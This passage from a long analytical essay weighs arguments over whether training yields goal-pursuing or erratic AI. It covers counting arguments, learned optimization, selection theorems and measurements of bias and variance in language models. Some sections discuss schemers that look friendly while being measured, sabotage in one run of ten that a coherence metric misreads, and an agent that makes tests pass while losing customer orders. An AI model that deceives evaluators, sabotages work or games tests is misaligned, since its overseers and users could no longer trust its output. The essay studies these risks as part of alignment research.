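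A defender of the theorems could accept this result, but it would imply that developers could remove the danger by adding harmless states. A more natural reply is that a sensible agent would value all the dreams about equally. But then the rearrangements are not equally likely, so the original count no longer supports its conclusion either. This is the problem of choosing coordinates again, because describing the same situation in more detail changes what "most" goals favour.

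Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, 18 give a crime the highest value. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that fraction without making this person more dangerous.

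However, we trust the person because we know something about how people acquire their values. The dispute is over whether training gives AI systems similarly decent values. Thorstad observes that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal is evidence that the model knows the right answer, but a scheming model would have given the same answer.

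Turner has since described both papers on power-seeking as work on "irrelevant counting arguments". One reason Turner gives is that reward in modern reinforcement learning controls how strongly each experience changes the model's parameters, and it doesn't follow that getting reward is the trained model's goal. Counting reward functions is therefore not the same as counting the goals that trained models might have. Turner still worries about other dangers, including states misusing AI and people giving AI agents large projects to carry out.

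### Whether training can reach a thin set of safe policies

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) uses measure zero to argue that developers cannot make AI safe. According to one of the paper's theorems, the safe policies form such a thin set that a generic training path never meets it. The proof takes as axioms that the safe set has dimension below $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of network parameters, that the initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, and that generic smooth paths do not meet sets of such low dimension.

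The third axiom comes from the geometric fact that two randomly placed lines in three-dimensional space almost never cross. But training paths aren't random in this way, because the loss determines the direction of every step. In the hundred-dimensional descent described earlier, the minimum is a single point, as thin as a set can be, yet every path heads straight for it.

For smooth gradient flow, the conclusion is true even without the axiom, for much the same reason that gradient descent avoids saddle points. Tracing the safe set back through training adds at most one dimension, so the starting points that lead to it still have no volume. But the hundred-dimensional descent also never exactly reaches its minimum, yet gets close enough for most purposes, and a model very close to a perfectly safe one might likewise be safe enough. Some training methods also reach thin sets exactly. For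 example, if developers penalize the total absolute size of the parameters, standard algorithms set many of them to exactly zero.

Yao tries to rule out near misses with another theorem, according to which even the networks that are safe with a margin of $\varepsilon$ have measure zero. Yao argues that every neighbourhood of a safe network contains an unsafe one, so the safe networks have zero volume. This doesn't follow, because every interval around an irrational number contains fractions, yet the irrational numbers take up the full length of the line. A safe network also need not have unsafe networks arbitrarily close to it. Yao describes the margin as a continuous function of the parameters, so a network whose margin is larger than $\varepsilon$ keeps a margin above $\varepsilon$ after any sufficiently small change.

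A tiny network is enough to refute the theorem. Let the output be $\max(0, wx+b)$ for inputs $x$ between −1 and 1, and call the network safe if its output never exceeds 1, even when the input shifts by up to 0.1. This requires

$$1.1\,|w| + b \le 1$$

If $w$ and $b$ are uniform between −1 and 1, 72.5% of networks are safe. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies had a probability of harm below 1%. Finding one of those policies takes about eight bits of selection.

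Yao also gives a purely combinatorial argument, in which exactly one of all the functions a system could compute is safe. Correct addition is also one function out of about $10^{430{,}100{,}828}$ in Belrose and Pope's example, but a network trained on 992 problems still learned to add numbers it had not seen. Safety may be much harder to learn than addition, but its rarity among functions doesn't show that it is.

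### The stadium builder

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned of extinction from AI and summarizes its case in an essay called *The Problem*. A LessWrong post, *MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution*, argues that the essay puts future AI systems into too broad a class. The post begins with someone who wonders how many children a new acquaintance has. This person reasons that the number is a nonnegative 32-bit integer and that almost all such integers are above a million, so the acquaintance probably has more than a million children. The post uses the term "diagnostic dilution" for the mistake of replacing what we know (that we are counting children) with something weaker that follows from it (that we have a 32-bit integer).

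The post then considers an AI that builds football stadiums without supervision. It would have to handle unreliable suppliers and difficult planning negotiations, so its behaviour would look goal-directed. In the post's reconstruction of MIRI's argument, the next step is that goal-directed agents in general tend to eliminate threats, so the stadium builder probably would too. But building a stadium doesn't require eliminating anyone, and the conclusion follows only if we ignore that this agent builds stadiums.

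Commenters raised several objections. People already know how to build stadiums and can check the result, which is not true of the tasks that would require a superintelligence. A stadium is also finished at some point, whereas an AI told to maximize a stadium's income indefinitely might have a use for the whole economy. And developers can't simply specify a stadium builder, because training gives them a system that looked like one during training but may behave differently afterwards.

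One commenter tried to show that dilution rarely does much harm. Let $Y$ be the broad class and $X$ a narrower class inside it, and let $N$ be the event that an agent does *not* eliminate threats. Then

$$P(X \mid Y) \le \frac{P(N \mid Y)}{P(N \mid X)}$$

If only 1% of goal-directed agents leave threats alone, but 80% of stadium builders do, then stadium builders make up at most 1.25% of goal-directed agents. So generalizing from the broad class is badly misleading only for unusual members. The commenter thought that systems able to complete long, complex tasks were the standard examples of goal-directed agents, not unusual ones.

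The inequality is correct, but it needs a probability measure $P$ over goal-directed agents, and the post's author replied that MIRI's argument has only a vague one. If $P$ counts conceivable agents, any particular kind of useful system will be far rarer than 1.25%, so the bound excludes nothing. If $P$ describes the agents that companies will actually train, the bound is informative, but the claim that 99% of them eliminate threats is then a forecast about training, which needs its own evidence.

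### Rejecting one count and keeping another

Claude replied to Hägele and colleagues that developers don't pick systems at random. Developers don't pick goals at random either, so anyone who accepts this reply can't also argue that an AI will probably have bad goals because most possible goals are bad. Belrose has asked how anyone could put a measure on the space of possible minds that isn't totally arbitrary. That question is an equally fair challenge to people who call the space enormous and to people who find it comforting that optimizers are a tiny part of all dynamical systems.

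A LessWrong post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox to argue that "a random goal" is as ambiguous as "a random chord". A commenter objected that the ambiguity hardly matters, because friendly goals are rare under almost every measure that doesn't already contain a lot of specific information about people. The author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce little more than a blob of brain. Yet legs are common among intelligent animals, because evolution favoured them. The commenter is probably right that friendly goals are rare under most measures, but training adds a great deal of specific information about people, and the disagreement is over whether it adds enough.

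It would be consistent to reject the count of systems and keep the count of goals if training constrains competence much more tightly than it constrains which goal a system pursues. Let $S$ be the event that a network does well in training. For two possible goals $g_1$ and $g_2$,

$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid S)}{P(g_2 \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid g_1)}{P(S \mid g_2)} \times \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)}$$

Incompetent networks almost never do well, so training removes them however common they were at first. But if networks with either goal do equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and training doesn't change the odds between the goals. In that case, we could infer almost nothing about a trained model from how rare competence was initially, but the initial rarity of good goals would still matter.

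In two small-scale experiments by Langosco and colleagues, training left the goal open and the agents competently pursued the wrong one. Thorstad describes one experiment, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. In the other, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a level, where a coin had always been, instead of learning to get the coin.

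But the second experiment also shows that training can determine which goal an agent learns. When the researchers moved the coin in a few percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to pursue it. A great many stranger goals also fitted those episodes, but the agent learned none of them. Training leaves the odds unchanged only between goals that lead to equally good behaviour in every training situation. A schemer's goal belongs in this group only if scheming doesn't worsen performance in training, and Carlsmith expects the extra reasoning to worsen it.

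Even where training leaves the odds unchanged, they are the odds among the initial networks, not the odds from a list that counts every goal equally. In the network with one input, "always 1" and "flip the input" fitted the training example equally well, but random networks that passed the test computed "always 1" three times as often as "flip the input".

The formula also assumes that a network has a goal that could vary while its competence stays the same. Belrose and Pope doubt this. They expect training to produce many rules of thumb that apply in different contexts, which people may or may not choose to summarize as a goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates thousands of treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Its explicit objective is to avoid lawsuits, but a more thorough search would mostly find plans that fool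 the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than clever schemes to prevent lawsuits. Carlsmith replies that explicit goals explain a lot of human behaviour, as when someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there. If future AI systems plan in the same way, it makes sense to ask which goals they have, though we still can't find out by counting the possible goals.

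Finally, the other side can use the same defence, since training may leave the consistency of a model's errors as open as its goals. Someone who expects bad goals because training leaves them open also has to take seriously the possibility that the model will pursue them erratically.

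## Whether training for competence favours goal pursuit

Training is more likely to produce a goal-pursuing model if pursuing goals helps a model do well in training. The parity premise is that optimization is no easier to train into a model than other properties. The growth premise is that the work required increases as models become more capable. But developers already select for success on long and varied tasks. If the models that succeed at such tasks tend to pursue goals, then developers will get goal pursuit without aiming for it, and the parity premise is false.

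### When searching is cheaper than memorizing

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training will produce a model that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A reactor controller that searches for the best gain qualifies, but one with a fixed gain of 3 doesn't, however well it performs.

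A few simple rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, so training has no need to produce a model that searches. Chess and Go have far too many positions for this, and the best programs in 2019 chose their moves by searching. Hubinger and colleagues explain the difference with a small model. Suppose an environment has $N$ different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply $P$ bits of selection in total. Producing a model that does $x$ bits of its own searching in each instance costs $f(x)$ of them, and training spends the rest on tuning the model's behaviour separately for each instance. Each instance then gets

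$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits of optimization. Training has to divide its tuning among all the instances, but the model can apply its whole search to whichever instance it is in. To take a made-up case, let $P$ be 10,000 and let $f(x) = x^2$.

| Instances | Best amount of search | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 bits | 997.5 bits | 1,002.5 bits | 1,000 bits |
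| 100 | 50 bits | 75 bits | 125 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 100 bits | 0 bits | 100 bits | 10 bits |

Search adds almost nothing with ten instances, but with a thousand, a model that searches gets ten times as much optimization as one that relies on tuned rules.

This is nearly the opposite of the growth premise. Here, more situations make tuned rules harder to produce but leave a search procedure no harder to produce, because Hubinger and colleagues assume that such a procedure looks much the same in every environment.

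The model also assumes that nothing learned in one instance helps in another. But a rule of thumb for finding bugs works in many programs, so learned collections of context-bound heuristics can cover much more than the table suggests. Training, like evolution, also has to reach a search algorithm through small, tolerable changes, and a partly built one may be useless.

Hubinger and colleagues thought most models of the time would be networks of tuned heuristics, because developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it. They expected search to become more likely if models had more time to compute and could store intermediate results. Language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer meet both conditions.

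Even if training favours search, it need not favour one particular goal. Search is useful because it adapts to the task, so a routine that can work towards many targets is more useful than one that can work towards only one. When training does produce a fixed objective, it can be any objective that does well on the training tasks, as with the agent that learned to run to the right instead of pursuing the coin. Hubinger and colleagues also assume, without argument, that a model that searches will have a coherent objective.

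### What competence at many goals requires

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth proposed searching for theorems about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. Such a theorem could refute the parity premise for a given property by proving that every sufficiently competent agent has that property.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this kind. They consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues also assume that

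- the environment has finitely many states, and its rules don't change
- the agent can eventually get from any state to any other
- the agent observes the state fully and has at least two actions
- the agent's choices involve no randomness.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can question the agent about enough goals can work out how its environment behaves. Let $p$ be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other given state. The agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat p$ with

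$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $p$ is one half and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as an optimal agent on goals with up to 101 steps, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points. For goals with up to 10,001 steps, it is at most 0.75 points.

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, a robot might have to push a sticking door that opens 70% of the time. The robot succeeds if it turns left first and the door then opens at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or if it turns right first and the door then opens more than $k$ times. An optimal robot turns right when $k$ is 6 or less and left when $k$ is 7 or more. This switch implies that the door's chance of opening is between about 65% and 74%, and a longer series of pushes would narrow the range. The robot's choices therefore contain information about the door's chance of opening, even if the robot has no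 explicit representation of that number.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities. They also tested a small agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It failed completely at some goals of every length, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the model they extracted from it still shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

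Two later papers relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't observe the whole state, provided that $\delta$ is less than one half. The limit is needed because an agent that settles every either-or goal by tossing a coin succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices reveal nothing. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of prediction tasks. Suppose each task is a bet in which the right choice wins at least 75% of the time and the wrong choice at most 25%. If the agent's average success is within 2% of the best possible, it can make the wrong choice at most 3% of the time. It must also remember enough to distinguish situations that call for opposite bets.

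These results count against a general form of the parity premise. Developers don't have to train a world model into an agent separately, because an agent that can do enough multi-step tasks must already have one. But a world model is not a goal. A weather forecaster can have an excellent model of storms without wanting one. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. The theorem also treats the goal as an input. An agent that pursued one goal of its own and ignored the goals it received would fail most of the tests, so competence across many goals selects for the ability to switch goals. (A schemer could still follow instructions for its own reasons.)

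The tests require little steering. Cifuentes notes that, because they have no time limit, an agent can do well by making the right first choice and then moving at random. It will eventually make the required number of attempts, and nothing it does can change the odds on each one. The proof therefore depends on what the agent knows, and hardly at all on how well it steers. Adding a deadline would require more steering, but Cifuentes warns that the theorem might then fail. Nayebi's results also depend on the choice of tasks, because an agent has to make only the distinctions that the tasks test. A theorem showing that competence requires a fixed goal would therefore need tasks that an agent cannot do well without one.

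### The cost of inconsistency

Another reason competence might lead to goal pursuit is that an agent that wastes resources through inconsistent choices will do worse than one that doesn't. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. After three trades it has its apple back and is three pence poorer. Economists call this a money pump.

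Rohin Shah argued that consistency alone implies nothing about how an AI will act, because every behaviour fits some utility function. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied in 2021 that consistency can make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. For her, the test is whether an agent's choices fit its actual preferences. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars are behaving identically, but the second couple has a reason to change something and will probably drive off eventually.

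An AI's owners also have reasons to remove its inconsistencies. If you refuse to pay \$13 for a red ball, and your AI assistant then buys you one for \$15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays, you have a reason to fix the assistant. Grace guesses that this pressure towards consistency also pushes AI towards goal-directed behaviour. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and it hasn't made people consistent in hundreds of thousands of years.

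In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines a stronger claim, that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent does this if its preferences satisfy four conditions, and the argument for the claim depends on showing that violating any of them exposes the agent to a sure loss. Bales finds no such argument for the condition called continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a catastrophe, however small. The trade may be unwise, but the penny buys a real reduction in risk, so it isn't a sure loss.

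The condition that an agent can rank any two options is also doubtful. Wentworth notes that an agent with internal state can avoid dominated strategies without having a single utility function. It may instead have several, and reject only those strategies that it could improve on by one measure without losing by another. Suppose a delivery robot changes its route only if the new route is better in time or energy and worse in neither. It will not switch in either direction between a route that takes 40 minutes and 20 units of energy and one that takes 60 minutes and 10 units. Nor will it switch in either direction between the 40-minute route and one that takes 61 minutes and 10 units. No single utility function fits these choices, because it would have to rate the 40-minute route equal to both of the others, although the robot prefers 60 minutes to 61. Yet no series of offers can leave the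 robot worse off in either time or energy. Bales suspects that a sure-loss argument for the ranking condition succeeds when the question is only how an AI will behave, but acknowledges that the philosopher Elliott Thornley disagrees.

Even where inconsistency could lead to a loss, avoiding it may not be worth the effort. Bales points out that company boards vote by majority, which can make a board's preferences circular even if each director's are consistent. Companies still use majority votes despite intense competition. A money pump does harm only if someone finds and exploits it, and anyone who wants to exploit an AI has other ways to do so, such as lying to it or using better knowledge of the stock market. Exact expected utility maximization can also require an impractical amount of computation, and developers could instead put their effort into making the system better at something else.

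Bales therefore defends the weaker conclusion that pressure from exploitation will push AI towards approximately maximizing expected utility, mostly in situations it often meets and those where exploitation is a serious risk. This is plausible, and training probably works in a similar way, since it can penalize only inconsistencies that lower a model's score on some training task.

A more intelligent agent distinguishes more options and so has more ways to be inconsistent, which gives the growth premise some support. Scoring each option and picking the highest would keep the agent consistent, but only if the scores didn't change with context. Even then, we couldn't infer the agent's goals from the stability of its scores, because the pressure is towards consistent trade-offs between goals, whatever the goals are.

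### One fixed goal or many changing ones

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions a common picture of advanced AI, in which an outer layer, or "wrapper", directs all of the AI's many skills towards one goal that never changes. The skills account for the AI's success. If an AI that wants to make paperclips plays chess well, that is because it has a routine aimed at winning chess games, since the goal of making paperclips doesn't help it find a good move.

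People are nostalgebraist's main counterexample. They can plan across many parts of their lives, but no fixed goal directs all of this planning, and they often welcome changes in what they want. A wrapper doesn't seem to be what made humans so much more capable than other apes. An agent that already has a fixed goal would try to keep it. This might explain why wrappers would last once they exist, but not why training would create one.

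A reply in the same discussion suggests that learning systems have something like a continuous distribution over goals, which depends on the situation and changes with experience. This fits the idea of context-bound heuristics. For example, a model could pursue correct code while programming and a friendly tone in conversation, without any higher goal that ranks the two. Another commenter expects any pull towards a fixed outer goal to be tiny compared with the pull of the goals people specify in training.

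The human example shows that human-level competence doesn't require a fixed goal. But people who finish long projects have to keep the same aim for months or years, so the example doesn't show that competence is possible without goals. A system could likewise pursue each of its projects coherently even if the projects had little to do with one another.

A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* distinguishes relative from absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well the same parts could work after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is the ability to bring many parts together for a task. The commenter thinks Google had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, but today's Google can carry out far larger projects, even if its departments duplicate work and get in each other's way. Similarly,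 an infant uses its perhaps five possible actions well to get fed and go to sleep, while an adult has thousands and wastes many of them.

Training for long projects selects for absolute coherence. It selects for relative coherence only where internal conflict causes projects to fail, and a very capable system may succeed despite a lot of conflict. Another commenter notes that such a system might even be right to leave its conflicts unresolved, if it can achieve more by putting the effort into its projects. Sohl-Dickstein may therefore be correct to expect that more intelligent systems will be less coherent in the relative sense, but this doesn't imply that they'll be bad at long projects.

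### Total error and long tasks

In the exchange with RobertM, Sohl-Dickstein argued that developers reduce a model's total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into consistent and inconsistent parts. Suppose the right answer to a question is $t$ and a model's answer $y$ varies between attempts. The average squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-t)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[y]-t\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y)$$

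The first term on the right, the squared bias, comes from a consistent mistake. The variance comes from differences between attempts, and its share of the total error is the model's error-incoherence. If the right answer is 100, a model that always answers 97 has an average squared error of 9. So does a model whose answers average 100 with a standard deviation of 3. A developer who looks only at total error can't tell these models apart, though the first has an error-incoherence of 0% and the second has one of 100%.

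Sohl-Dickstein is right that total error doesn't determine what share of it is inconsistent, but some ways of reducing total error change that share a great deal. For example, a model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9 has a total error of 10, of which 90% is inconsistent. If the developer runs it 81 times independently and averages the answers, the variance falls to 1/9 while the bias stays the same. Total error drops to about 1.1 and the inconsistent share drops to 10%, even though the developer was only trying to get better answers.

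Averaging doesn't work for long tasks such as writing a large program, but an agent's self-correction has a similar effect. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and its chance of completing 1,000 is about 0.004%. Now suppose it notices some of its errors and redoes those steps with the same reliability.

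| Steps | Corrects nothing | Notices 90% of errors | Notices 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 36% |

An agent could instead avoid errors, but to have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one, it could make only about one error in every 9,500 steps. Few people work that accurately. People complete long projects by noticing and fixing errors, and long tasks strongly favour agents that do the same.

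An agent that corrects its errors has to compare the current situation with what the task requires and act to reduce the difference. This makes it an optimizer in Flint's sense, because it keeps moving towards a target after disturbances, including those it causes itself. The parity premise therefore looks false for long tasks, because training for success directly selects for pursuit of the task's goal, while many other properties contribute nothing to success. Some of the correction can happen outside the model, as when a compiler or human reviewer rejects faulty code, and this reduces the pressure on the model to notice errors itself. But the model still has to respond by returning to the task.

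Self-correction can't fix a mistake about the target, because the agent checks its work against its own understanding of the target. Suppose a user wants a program that handles every customer order, but the agent consistently thinks its task is to make the existing tests pass. As it gets better at long tasks, it will recover from more of its inconsistent errors, such as typing errors, failed commands and dead ends, and will more reliably deliver a program that passes the tests but loses some orders.

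It might also misunderstand the task differently on each attempt. Error-incoherence would then stay high even though the agent pursues a definite target each time, so Sohl-Dickstein's point about the division of error still applies to differences between attempts. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* doubts that this arrangement is stable, because an agent that picks its target at random has to remember its choice. If it forgets, it may pick another target the next day and undo its own work.

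The same problem arises when a project is too big for one session or one agent. Agents that take over each other's work need a shared understanding of the goal, so selecting for success on such projects also favours consistency between copies of a model. But the agents can get this understanding from written instructions, and it can change with the next project. A shared misunderstanding will also survive training if it leads to success on the training projects.

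## What measurements of trained models show

Sohl-Dickstein considers it an open question whether capable models will fail consistently or erratically. Hägele and colleagues tested this by giving models the same tasks many times and checking whether they went wrong in the same way each time. Other researchers have tested whether a model's preferences are consistent with one another, and how fully a model uses its abilities to reach a goal. These studies examine systems that training has produced, so they provide more direct evidence about the outcome distribution than any count of possible systems. But each covers at most a few dozen models, and most of those models are now old.

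### Bias and variance over repeated attempts

Statisticians usually measure bias and variance by training a model many times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied the random draws that produce its text and, in some tests, the worked examples in its prompt. They calculate error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, over a whole set of questions $q_i$:

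$$\frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

For a multiple-choice question, we can write each answer as a list, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, and take the squared distance to the correct list. A wrong answer then has an error of 2. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly 70% of the time and picks each wrong option 10% of the time. Its average error is 0.6. Its average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which gives a squared bias of

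$$0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.12$$

The other 0.48 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 80%. If the model picked the same wrong option whenever it erred, the figure would be 70%. If it picked that option on every attempt, the figure would be zero. (The main results use a related formula based on KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The squared distance gave similar trends.)

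The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba with up to 32 billion parameters. All write out a chain of reasoning before answering. They took two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge). They also answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would feel about being disconnected, and the commercial models worked on SWE-bench, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

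On SWE-bench, automated tests check the model's code. If a test passes in a fraction $p$ of the runs, its error is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Adding these up over all the tests shows that error-incoherence is the share of runs, on average, that pass the same test as a randomly chosen failure.

This interpretation also reveals a weakness in the measure, which can rate purposeful sabotage as mostly incoherent. Suppose an agent sabotages a program in one run out of ten, always in the same way and for the same reason. The test that catches the sabotage passes in the other nine runs, so the error-incoherence is 90%. In the discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, Sohl-Dickstein argued that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true only if the model acts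 on its plan in most runs and does so while researchers are measuring it, when, as RobertM pointed out, a schemer would look friendly.

### The effect of longer reasoning

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on every kind of task. For Qwen3 on GPQA, the rise was almost the same at every model size, even though the larger models gave more correct answers. Hägele and colleagues also asked the safety questions in an open-ended form and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These answers usually varied more when the model had reasoned for longer. In one of the most extreme cases, Claude Sonnet 4 kept switching between two opposite answers to a question about being disconnected.

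Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. They found the same on SWE-bench when they divided the runs by number of actions.

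The control doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic, because on some questions longer thought may make more answers seem plausible. Suppose a short argument can make only one wrong option look right, while a long argument can make any of the three wrong options look right. If the model is 70% accurate either way, the figures from the example above apply, and error-incoherence would rise from 70% to 80% because of the question.

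That explanation doesn't carry over directly to the programming problems, where each test can only pass or fail, so the difference must come from how the failures are distributed. For example, if the short runs always pass one test and always fail another, they score 50% with an error-incoherence of zero. If the long runs pass each test half the time, they also score 50%, but with an error-incoherence of 50%. So when runs at the same problem are longer, it seems harder to predict which tests they will fail. The cause could be the length itself or whatever made those runs long.

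One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* considered the paper's main result obvious, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes, so mistakes must make up a larger share of the error unless misaligned behaviour also increases. But bias in these experiments includes consistent mistakes, such as a common misconception about chemistry, and hard questions could have produced more of those. The comment is right, though, that the measured bias is weak evidence of how often training produces a model with the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues say they don't believe the training objectives for these tasks were meaningfully misspecified, so the bias they measured is mostly what a model reliably gets wrong.

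Developers can also use a setting to let a model reason for longer. This improved performance, and it slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging had a much larger effect. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities within groups of up to 32 answers. As expected from theory, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged while bias stayed the same, so error-incoherence dropped. The split between bias and variance therefore depends on the whole system that a company deploys, including any software around the model. An agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as deleting a database, but it could still check its plans before acting.

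### The effect of model size

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of model size by sorting the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bias and variance both fell with size at every difficulty level, but bias fell faster than variance on the hardest questions. Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than size did.

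RobertM objected to the paper's abstract, which emphasizes that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings in the paper's summary of the subject show a clear rise. However, one is a survey of people's opinions and the other uses tiny networks the researchers trained themselves. For actual language models, the evidence is that size makes errors more consistent on easy questions and perhaps less consistent on the hardest.

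For a 2023 survey, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists, mostly with backgrounds in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this was true separately for living creatures, organisations and AI models.

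The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. The question covered both how well a single utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A person with many unrelated interests could score low on the first and high on the second. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that we may rank crows below sea anemones for coherence just because we understand less of what crows do. The survey provides evidence about how people see intelligent entities, but almost none about what training produces.

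### Networks that imitate an optimizer

The experiment closest to the rarity argument trained small networks to behave like an optimizer. Hägele and colleagues chose a loss with four coordinates,

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{T}A(x-b)$$

where $b$ is the minimum and the matrix $A$ makes the loss 50 times as steep in one direction as in another. A conventional program descended this loss from 20,000 random starting points, taking 4,096 short steps each time. The researchers then trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to read the current position as a string of digits and write out the program's next step. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. In the test, each network made 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 new starting points, with every step beginning where its own previous step had ended.

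Larger networks followed the correct path for longer and finished with a lower loss. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. If large language models learn in the same order, developers are more likely to get a model that pursues the right goal erratically than one that reliably pursues the wrong goal.

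But variance has a different meaning here. The networks always wrote the most probable digit, so a second run from the same starting point would have repeated the first. The researchers instead measured how the final positions varied between starting points. If those starting points are spread evenly around the minimum, a network that never moves finishes at the minimum on average. It therefore has no bias and an error-incoherence of 100%, although it isn't pursuing anything. RobertM raised a related problem with the small networks, whose bias came from an inability to follow the path rather than from aiming somewhere else.

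The experiment also shows that training can find networks that are rare among randomly initialized ones. Exact optimizers of this loss have measure zero under any distribution of parameters with a density, and a randomly initialized network is practically certain not to be even a near-optimizer. Yet ordinary training produced networks that came close to the minimum, and the larger ones came closer. When developers train directly for optimization, the outcome distribution concentrates near optimizers. The experiment barely tests the growth premise, because the networks grew while the problem kept its four coordinates. Testing that premise would also require increasing the number of coordinates.

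### What the measure counts as coherent

A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error-incoherence of zero, so it counts as perfectly coherent by this measure. Sohl-Dickstein accepts this. One commenter didn't think it mattered much, because the paper is about highly capable systems, and a measure can be useful for such systems even if it gives odd results for broken ones.

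Another commenter described a problem that does concern capable systems. In many games, the best strategy is to choose at random, as when a poker player bluffs at random so that opponents can't predict when. The measure treats different choices in identical situations as variance, so a perfect player could count as highly incoherent, as could a novelist's assistant that offers a new idea each time. This doesn't affect the results on GPQA or MMLU, where each question has one right answer, but it would matter to anyone who applied the measure to negotiation, security or other contests between agents.

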